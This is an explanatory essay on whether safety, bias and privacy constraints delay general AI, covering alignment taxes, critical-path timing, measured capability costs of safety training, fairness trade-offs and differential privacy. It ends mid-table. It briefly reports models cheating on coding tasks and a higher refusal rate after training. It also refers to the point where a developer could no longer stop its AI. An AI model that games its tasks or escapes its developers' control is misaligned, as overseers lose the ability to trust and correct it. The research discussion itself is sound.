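# Do safety and ethical constraints slow the path to general AI, and is the delay worth it?

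## How can a safety or ethical constraint delay general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Governments, researchers and some of the companies' own staff want them to work under constraints, which are rules, tests, safeguards or training steps that a law imposes or a company adopts to prevent harm. A constraint can take time, money or computing power, so it may delay AGI. Whether it does depends more on how companies build these systems than on ethics.

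Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to check this with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a looser definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both, arguing that human cognition is not very general and that Hassabis's definition leaves out physical tasks such as walking. A stricter definition puts the arrival of AGI later, but it doesn't change how a constraint could affect that date.

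Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and far exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and much of the case for delay is based on the fear that a very capable system might pursue different goals. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time.

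### How developers make a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little tendency to do what a user wants. Developers then shape its behaviour through further training, in which they show it good answers, reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they connect the model to filters, tools and a user interface, and put it to use.

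The first users of a new model are usually the company's own employees. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Anthropic's staff were already working with snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of its training. Some of this internal work is AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists machine-learning engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models among the tasks that companies give to their internal models. Using AI models to improve the next generation of models is called recursive self-improvement, and through it a model can bring AGI closer before any customer has used that model.

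Constraints can enter at any of these stages. The disputed ones concern bias, privacy and control. To reduce bias, developers can filter the training data so that it represents topics and sources more evenly. At the same stage, they can protect privacy by removing personal information they should not use. Control means keeping a system safe and answerable to people. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports an example from November 2026, when Dario Amodei said that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The bias and privacy measures mostly add work at the start of the process, whereas Anthropic's wait comes between one model and the next.

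### Three taxes and a refusal

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the disadvantages of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

A performance tax is a loss of ability. Suppose the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned one scores Z′, which is lower. Leike's suggestion is to ask how much more compute the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to climb back to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one therefore pays 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the compute and pays 30%. (Leike's post has 40% here, which counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would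 have had to produce one of them anyway.)

Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning a model: researchers' time, compute, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike guesses that the development tax for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. It adds up because the steps happen in sequence. Staff collect prompts and model answers, train the model on them, collect people's comparisons between outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, use its predictions as rewards to train the first, and have people evaluate the result. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three because the team could reuse data and code. Leike doubts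 that reuse will keep saving time, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques, especially once their tasks get too hard for people to judge.

Only this last tax is measured in time. The other two cause delay indirectly, by taking compute and people away from capabilities research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which the length of the tasks an AI can complete depends on compute and algorithms, and improving algorithms requires experiments that also use compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The model assumes that AI can't rapidly improve itself through software alone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting compute to slow AI deliberately. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of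 compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the runaway phase of AI improving AI by a year. Their plan would slow research without making anyone wait for a test.

A developer can also delay general AI by deciding not to build or release a model. Leike's scheme leaves out this fourth route because it assumes that the aligned model eventually ships. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* comes close to it in describing the maximum tax, where aligning a system destroys all of its performance and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Unlike the seven steps of a training pipeline, a refusal has no natural length. It lasts until the company changes its mind, and it delays AGI for everyone only if nobody else builds the same thing in the meantime.

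### Building later and releasing later

A capability delay postpones building a model of a given ability, while a release delay postpones letting people use a model that already exists. Leike's time-to-deployment tax is primarily a release delay, because it is measured from when the pretrained model is finished.

The difference between delaying a release and delaying capability matters more as companies use their own models for research. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. A rule that only blocks public release would not slow that internal work and might even speed it up. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a release takes a lot of labour: misuse filters, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners,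 legal review, and extra training in skills like designing slides, which are of little use for building the next model. All of this slows internal research, so a company that stopped releasing its best models could go faster. Patel proposes forbidding companies to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Under that rule, delaying a release would also delay the development of more capable models.

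Existing law only partly covers companies' internal use of their AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use. According to Pistillo, it is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal use.

A safety constraint that holds back a product can also delay investment in later models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will scale up in increments, releasing products to gauge the returns before they commit to more compute. If so, delaying a product can delay the next data centre, and eventually the next model. This effect is probably weak for a company that can raise money on the promise of models the public hasn't seen.

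### The critical path

A safety or ethical constraint delays general AI only if the next step towards general AI has to wait for it. In project planning, the longest chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before is called the critical path. Lengthening a step on this path delays the whole project, while a step outside it can take longer without causing a delay until its own chain becomes the longest.

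Suppose a company finishes training a model in month 0. Its next training run will take six months. A safety test of the finished model takes three months, and the company won't release it until the test ends.

| Schedule | Next run starts | Next model finished | Capability delay | Release delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | Month 0 | Month 6 | – | – |
| Test, then next run | Month 3 | Month 9 | 3 months | 3 months |
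| Test alongside next run | Month 0 | Month 6 | None | 3 months |
| Test, then next run, but new chips arrive only in month 2 | Month 3 | Month 9 | 1 month | 3 months |

In the bottom row, the next run could not have started before month 2 anyway, so only the last month of testing delays it. In general, if a test takes t months and the next run has to wait s months for other reasons, the test delays the next model by t − s months, or not at all if s is larger.

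The "none" in the table applies only if there are spare staff and chips for the test. If the test took a tenth of the training chips for its three months, the next run would finish about nine days late. Testing alongside the next run also gives less protection than finishing the test first, because if the test finds a serious flaw in month 3, that run is already half done and may well have the same flaw.

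The delay a constraint causes can differ greatly from the constraint's length, as Anthropic's recent measures show. The company put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz reports, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to improve its alignment. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continued in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the six weeks would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimated delay is longer for the 14-day wait, which keeps each new model out of the research itself. If Anthropic keeps up the wait throughout the period in which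 AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These are medians from a model, and other assumptions give other answers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies a 14-day wait by six generations of models to get 84 days. This assumes that no progress happens during each wait, so every day of waiting adds a day of delay. The 84 days also apply to a different endpoint, the moment when Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

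A company may also make up part of a delay later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a limit on training compute and concludes that progress will be faster afterward if the limit ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been.

### The argument in premises

The claim that safety and ethics force a hard choice about AGI needs four premises:

1. Constraints take time, or take compute and staff that would otherwise have saved time.
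2. That time is on the critical path to AGI.
3. Waiting for AGI has a cost.
4. Waiting lowers the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that building or deploying advanced AI ends in irreversible disaster.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Some constraints may take no extra time overall because they also improve the product. According to Leike, for example, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. A constraint that does take time, but isn't on the critical path, may reduce the company's revenue without delaying AGI. Any benefit must then come from what the constraint does directly, such as finding a flaw, rather than from giving the world more time.

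In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that delaying AI would do a great deal of harm. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease a few years before its cure arrived. If waiting did no harm, the slightest doubt about safety would justify waiting indefinitely. The harm would be smaller if existing models could deliver much of the benefit in the meantime. Larsen and Dean's plan relies on this, since it moves compute from research towards serving customers.

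Analyses of delay often assume that waiting lowers risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the probability that an AGI is aligned as π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which that research succeeds. If λ is 0.5 per year, one year gives a 39% chance of alignment, two years 63% and three years 78%, so each further year adds less. If λ were zero, waiting would not make alignment more likely, and the delay would be a pure loss. Tan assumes that λ is above zero and does not try to measure it.

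λ stands here for what one might call safety productivity, or how much a given amount of extra time or research lowers the catastrophe probability. People who favour slowing down disagree about it. Amodei thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. In Tan's formula the gap between such views is easy to produce: a 90% chance of alignment takes 4.6 years if λ is 0.5, and 23 years if λ is 0.1.

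## What does making a model safe cost in capability and effort?

Researchers usually measure how safety training affects capability by testing a model before and after it. *SAVeR²* (2026) writes the difference as Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J is the score on reasoning tasks and θ₀ and θ are the model's parameters before and after training. A negative Δ is called a "safety tax", which is the same as Leike's performance tax. On individual capability tests, researchers have reported losses of more than 40 points and gains of about 7, and much of that spread comes from differences in training method.

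### InstructGPT and the first trade-off curves

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives the best-known early figures on lost capability. Training GPT-3 on human feedback lowered its scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining into the feedback training raised all four scores. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point worked less well, because it lost much of the gain in human approval and never fully restored the two reading scores.

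Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is the work a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day). InstructGPT's supervised stage took 4.9, and training its reinforcement learning model took 60. About 40 contractors wrote or ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts. Leike's guess of 5–20% also counts researchers' time.

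*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how a model's abilities changed during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whereas the InstructGPT paper compared models before and after it. The experiment used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a second model picked the answer that people would probably like best, and the first model trained on the chosen answers. As predicted approval rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so alignment and that ability did not conflict for part of the training.

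Lin and colleagues then compared ways of limiting the damage, including stopping early, restricting how far the parameters could move, and replaying pretraining data. Most of them restored ability but lowered approval. The best compromise was simply to average the model's parameters from before and after the feedback training. Replaying old data beat averaging only on reading comprehension, probably because even a generous replay covered about 0.03% of the pretraining data.

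They also tried a refined version, with different averaging weights for different layers, on Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other developers had already aligned. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. If an adjustment that takes little compute after training can improve both alignment and capability, then part of the original capability loss didn't contribute to alignment.

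### Reasoning models can lose much more

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, s1.1-32B, safety training consisting of five passes over 1,000 examples. They then tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

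| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then safety training on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then safety training on reasoned refusals | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure and wiped out everything the reasoning training had added, and more. Each of these examples paired a harmful question with the same few words of thinking and a refusal, and there were no ordinary problems in the mix. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to think less about everything. The reasoned refusals, from a dataset called SafeChain, cost 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point drop on that test is three problems.)

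Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but the results from their other two models suggest that this is too strong. After training on SafeChain, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO-32B got worse at science without getting safer, its loss reflects bad training rather than a trade-off with safety. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own way of reasoning.

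The same method can also reduce capability much more in one model than in another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that, at a higher alignment strength, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.2 to 65.5, while Llama3.1-8B's fell only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both base models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, by about 5 and 7 points.

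*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that, in models that take images as well as text, safety training mostly lowered scores on tests that need reasoning, such as mathematics with diagrams, and left scores on simple questions about pictures largely unchanged. Reasoning is the ability developers most need for AI research, so a loss there matters more for the date of AGI than losing a few points on translation tests.

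### Training that avoids most of the loss

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute part of the safety tax to training by imitation. Ordinary safety training gives the model a finished answer and trains it to reproduce every token (a word or part of a word). But a model decides whether to refuse almost at once. Using 500 harmful questions, Fu and colleagues compared a model with a copy that was instructed to be safe. The two differed most in the first 10 tokens and much less after the first 30. Training on the whole answer therefore disturbs a lot of behaviour unrelated to the decision whether to refuse.

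Their alternative lets the model write its own answer and, at each token, nudges it towards what the safety-instructed copy would have written there. Almost nothing changes where the two already agree. This method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than imitation did on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The biggest advantage was 8.85 points, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

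Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, go further and forbid the changes that would do the damage. Their method works like this:

1. Treat one layer of the model as a matrix W, which turns its inputs K into outputs WK.
2. Run 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and code through the model, and record K.
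3. During safety training, allow only changes D to the matrix for which DK = 0. Then (W + D)K = WK, so the layer responds to the ordinary questions exactly as before.

In practice K touches nearly every direction at least a little, so Niu and colleagues ignore the directions it touches least, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only inputs that resemble the recorded ones. Even so, on Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench test fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. The model's MATH score rose from 74.8 to 75.1, and its coding score hardly changed. An older method, SafeRLHF, lowered the same model's MATH score to 44.6 and more than doubled the success rate of the harmful requests.

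Most of the other losses from Niu and colleagues' method were under one point. The largest in their results was 2.9 points, for Llama3-8B on a test of following instructions. The method still involves a trade-off between safety and ability. When they raised the number of protected ordinary questions from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe, because the added protection left fewer allowable changes.

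The makers of both models had already given them safety training, so Niu and colleagues measured only the effect of adding more. In nearly all of this work, "safety" means refusing harmful requests. That falls far short of aligning a very capable system, and nobody has measured how much effort that would take or how much capability it would sacrifice.

Surveys of this research disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable and notes that a slight loss remains even with the better methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the studies measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The second view fits the results for refusal training on small models better, because the same few models show large losses or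 none depending on the method.

### Safety and capability as directions

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a geometric account of how much of the loss better training could remove and how much would remain.

A language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Let v and c be arrows of length 1, with v pointing in the direction that makes the model safer and c in the direction that most improves some capability. Each capability has its own c, and together these arrows span what Young calls the capability subspace.

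Alignment training moves the point by some amount δ. Training methods usually penalise straying far from the original model, so δ has length at most B. The gain in safety is the part of δ that lies along v, and the change in capability is the part that lies along c.

The tax rate τ is the squared length of the shadow that v casts on the capability subspace:

τ = ‖P v‖²

Here P is the projection onto the capability subspace. τ is 0 when safety is at right angles to every capability and 1 when safety lies entirely within that subspace.

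To leave all capabilities alone, δ has to be at right angles to the subspace. By Pythagoras, the part of v outside the subspace has length √(1 − τ), so the most safety one can gain at no capability cost is

B√(1 − τ)

Suppose B = 1 and there is one capability, which pulls partly against safety, so that the cosine of the angle between v and c is −0.6. Then τ = 0.36, and the free safety gain is √0.64 = 0.8. Training that ignores capability altogether would move straight along v and gain 1.0, but lose 0.6 of capability. The first 80% of the possible safety is free, and the last 20% is expensive. Points in between follow from Young's general formula, in which α is the angle, S the safety gain and C the change in capability:

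S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Accepting a capability loss of 0.2 gives S = 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90. This is a third of the full loss, and it provides half of the remaining safety.

If the cosine is +0.6 instead, the tax rate τ is still 0.36, because squaring removes the sign, but moving straight along v now *raises* capability by 0.6. Young says that any safety gain requires a capability loss when τ = 1, but by Young's own formulas this is true only if the two directions oppose each other. τ measures how entangled safety and capability are, and the sign of the cosine is also needed to tell whether improving safety reduces capability. Young does allow for a negative tax, where improving a capability also improves safety.

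The effects of two safety goals on a capability can cancel out. Suppose the goals are at right angles, and that pursuing the first alone would raise the capability by 0.5 while pursuing the second alone would lower it by 0.5. Pursuing both equally would leave the capability unchanged.

Young then splits the tax rate into two parts, τ = τ₀ + R(d). The first part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves, and scale doesn't remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on much the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what the reader believes. The second part, R(d), exists because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share space. If these accidental overlaps are random, R is roughly m/d, where m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident, and it shrinks as models get bigger.

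Suppose, in the same numerical example, that several capabilities have a joint tax rate of 0.36, of which 0.20 is irreducible and 0.16 accidental. A model with four times as many dimensions would have an accidental part of 0.04 and a tax rate of 0.24, and the free safety gain would rise from 0.80 to 0.87. The gain could never exceed √0.8 ≈ 0.89, however large the model. This assumes that the number of accidentally overlapping capabilities stays the same. If that number grows in proportion to the model's dimensions, a larger model doesn't increase the gain.

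The theory needs quite a few assumptions:

- Safety and capabilities are (at least locally) straight directions, which researchers can find.
- The training makes only a small change to the model. A large one could rotate the directions themselves.
- The results concern average behaviour. Young expects safety against deliberate attacks to cost more.
- The scaling result treats accidental overlaps as random, though real models organise what they learn.
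- Someone has already picked the right safety direction. A model can move cheaply along the wrong one.

Young doesn't count the earlier experiments as evidence, since many other theories would fit them equally well, and proposes testing the theory by measuring the tax on each task across a family of models of different sizes to see which taxes shrink as the models grow. Some of the earlier results also fit the theory only loosely. Young reads Niu and colleagues' exceptions as mathematics and coding, but their largest loss was in following instructions. Young attributes the heavy losses that Huang and colleagues found to reasoning and safety relying on some of the same machinery, but those losses varied so much with the training data that most of them probably have little to do with geometry. The formulas describe the best possible training, and training on short refusals is far from that.

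### From lost capability to lost months

Suppose that an aligned model needs T% more effective training compute to match an unaligned one, where "effective" means that better algorithms count as extra compute. If a developer's effective compute grows g-fold each year, the developer has to wait until it has grown by a factor of 1 + T/100. That takes

ln(1 + T/100) / ln(g) years

With T = 40 and g = 4, this is 0.336/1.386 = 0.24 years, or about 2.9 months.

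Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that better algorithms contribute roughly another factor of three a year. So g is about 15 for effective compute, or about 5 for hardware alone. The table also includes a much slower case because Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow.

| Extra compute needed | g = 2 | g = 5 | g = 15 |
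| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10 days | 4 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 22 days | 13 days |
| 40% | 177 days | 76 days | 45 days |
| 100% | 365 days | 157 days | 93 days |

InstructGPT's additional training compute belongs in the top row. Even if safety training doubled the compute needed, the delay would be only three to five months at recent rates of compute growth. The same proportional increase causes a longer delay when compute grows slowly, so safety training could delay progress more just because chips and power become harder to get.

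A fixed tax causes a constant lag but doesn't change the rate of progress. If T stays at 40% and g at 5, the aligned model is 76 days behind this year and will still be 76 days behind in ten years. A growing tax also slows progress. If the factor 1 + T/100 grows h-fold each year, the compute left after the tax grows only g/h-fold, and progress slows by a fraction ln(h)/ln(g), stopping entirely if h equals g. With h = 1.2 and g = 5, progress is 11% slower. Starting from no tax, the lag would be 1.4 months after one year and 6.8 months after five, by which time T would be about 149%.

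So it matters a great deal whether alignment gets harder as models improve, and the experiments provide almost no evidence on that. The part of the alignment tax that Young considers accidental would shrink with scale, which suggests the tax will fall. But Leike warns that the techniques will need replacing once people can't judge a model's work, which could make it rise.

The experiments also measure the loss in test points rather than in T. A rough way to convert is to divide the points lost by the points frontier models gain on the test in a year. If they gain 20 a year, a loss of 2 points equals about five weeks of progress. On a test where progress is slow, the same loss would equal much more time.

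All of this assumes that the company has to use the safety-trained model for the work that leads to AGI. It could instead keep a copy from before the safety training for its own researchers. Customers would then get the less capable model and capability progress would hardly slow, but the company would be using the less safe model for AI research.

### When safety training raises scores

The formula also works with a negative T, which gives a head start instead of a lag. There is decent evidence that this happens.

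InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on reading tests, but contractors preferred its answers about 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When a task required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

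In 2022, the obvious alternative to human feedback was to train on large public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Ouyang and colleagues tried two of these, FLAN and T0. Against a common baseline, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, won 73% of comparisons, while the model trained on FLAN won 30% and the one trained on T0 won 27%. At the time, human feedback added something that the cheaper method didn't. OpenAI went on to use it for ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money into AI, so this alignment technique has very probably brought AGI closer.

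A more recent experiment at OpenAI found gains in reasoning itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of compute. One received only standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm, and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, by 9.1 points on average.

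The model's abilities didn't suffer. It scored 76.2% on GPQA, against 71.5%, and 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, against 23.4%. It also did better on competition mathematics and following instructions, though those differences could be due to chance. The clearest drawback was that it was more cautious, refusing 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%.

It isn't obvious why honesty training would help with graduate-level physics. The software gains may come from the model cheating less on coding tasks and so solving more of them. In a related run, where the added conversations were all about health, the model did cheat much less on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The error bars reflect variation between test questions, not chance differences between training runs. These models also score in the seventies on GPQA, well behind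 the current frontier. Still, this comparison is much fairer than most because the control model had the same compute, so the gains don't come from extra training.

### Is it safety research at all?

If alignment work makes models better, a sceptic can question whether it should count as alignment work. Ren and colleagues made this objection systematically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability tests into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests correlated with it. Many correlated strongly with both general capability and the amount of training compute. On such a test, a company can report progress on safety just by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues want safety research to aim at properties that are measurably separate from general capability.

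Money and staff that a company counts as safety spending may be speeding up AGI, so the development tax may be smaller than the budget suggests, or even negative. The safety gain may be smaller too, if the next model would have improved on the same test anyway.

A safety property can be valuable even if it improves as models become more capable. A model that invents fewer facts is safer for a patient who asks it about medication, whatever made it more accurate. But that doesn't show that the improvement required safety researchers.

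Some safety properties clearly don't emerge just from making a model more capable. Reasoning training raised the average score of Huang and colleagues' main model from 41 to 63, but it also raised its share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. Waiting for a more capable model would not have produced safer behaviour there. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded beneficial traits, a further control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. It led to no significant improvement on ten representative tests of alignment and health. The safety gains came from rewarding the beneficial traits, and ordinary product training on the same material would not have produced them.

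Some of the overlap is deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a method with a low alignment tax because they thought developers might not adopt one with a high tax. That is sensible, but it biases the evidence. The safety methods that companies use and publish figures for are mostly the ones that turned out to have a low tax, so their low measured taxes are little help in estimating the tax of a more demanding safeguard.

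## Do bias and privacy rules slow the frontier?

Rules on bias and privacy have delayed AI products in Europe and probably slowed some European companies, but there is little sign that they have slowed the frontier. Differential privacy, a privacy technique, could set the frontier back by years if every developer had to use it, but no major law requires that.

### Why fairness can cost accuracy

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. The estimates are right on average, so of the people whom the model puts at 80%, 80% would repay. There are 100 applicants in each of two groups:

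- Group A has 50 people at 80% and 50 at 20%.
- Group B has 20 people at 80%, 40 at 40% and 40 at 20%.

The bank makes the fewest mistakes if it lends to everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. It then approves 40 of the 50 people in group A who would repay, but only 16 of the 40 in group B. A reliable applicant therefore has an 80% chance of getting a loan in group A and a 40% chance in group B, even though nobody at the bank intended the difference.

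To equalise those chances, the bank can lower the cut-off for group B so that it also lends to the 40 people who are 40% likely to repay. Of these, 16 would repay and 24 would not, so lending to them all results in 24 mistakes, eight more than refusing them all.

| Rule | Reliable applicants approved in A | Reliable applicants approved in B | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cut-off | 80% | 40% | 76% |
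| Lower cut-off for B | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| One cut-off, better data on B | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Equalising one kind of error can also make another less equal, so somebody has to decide which error matters more. With a single cut-off, the bank lends to 20% of the people in group A who won't repay, and to 7% of those in group B. Lowering the cut-off raises group B's figure to 47%.

In the bottom row, the bank has collected more information about the 40 people in the middle of group B and can now tell that 20 of them have a 70% chance of repaying and the other 20 only 10%. With the original cut-off, it makes fewer mistakes and treats the groups almost equally. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, states more generally that fairness has to reduce accuracy only if there is no way to make the model more accurate for the worse-off group.

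Reducing bias can have a negligible effect on accuracy even without better data. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, looked at four programmes that could help only a fixed number of people or projects. One was a Kansas county's mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. Before any adjustment, a white person who went on to be jailed was about 50% more likely to be on the outreach list than a non-white person who did. Rodolfa and colleagues used past data to set a separate cut-off for each group, then tested the cut-offs on a later period. The disparities mostly disappeared, and in all four programmes the share of selected cases that needed help changed by less than one percentage point.

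With a fixed number of places, changing the cut-offs swaps people near the line in one group for people near the line in the other. If their risks are similar, the swap reduces accuracy very little. That won't hold everywhere, and *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) describes the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as close to universal, though its strength depends on the application.

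Who is right makes little difference to when AGI arrives. These are small models that score people for one decision, and an organisation can change a cut-off after the model is finished. For language models, the losses from reducing bias are part of the alignment tax.

### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, personal details included. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this. Let M be a training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible results. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

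P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so someone who began with a 50% belief that a record was in the data could become at most 88% sure by studying the model.

Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step:

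1. Draw a random batch of examples, and work out separately for each one how the model's parameters should change to fit it.
2. Shrink any change above a fixed size, so that no single example has much influence.
3. Add the changes together, add random noise, and update the model with the result.

The noise hides what any one example contributed, but it also obscures what the model learns from all of them. Very large batches help because the useful signal grows with the batch and the noise needn't grow as fast, but they take a lot of compute. Google's VaultGemma has only 1 billion parameters, yet each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is about 53 trillion tokens in total, or four times the size of its dataset.

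When Google released it in 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), the paper on the model, compares it with a recent Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
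| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

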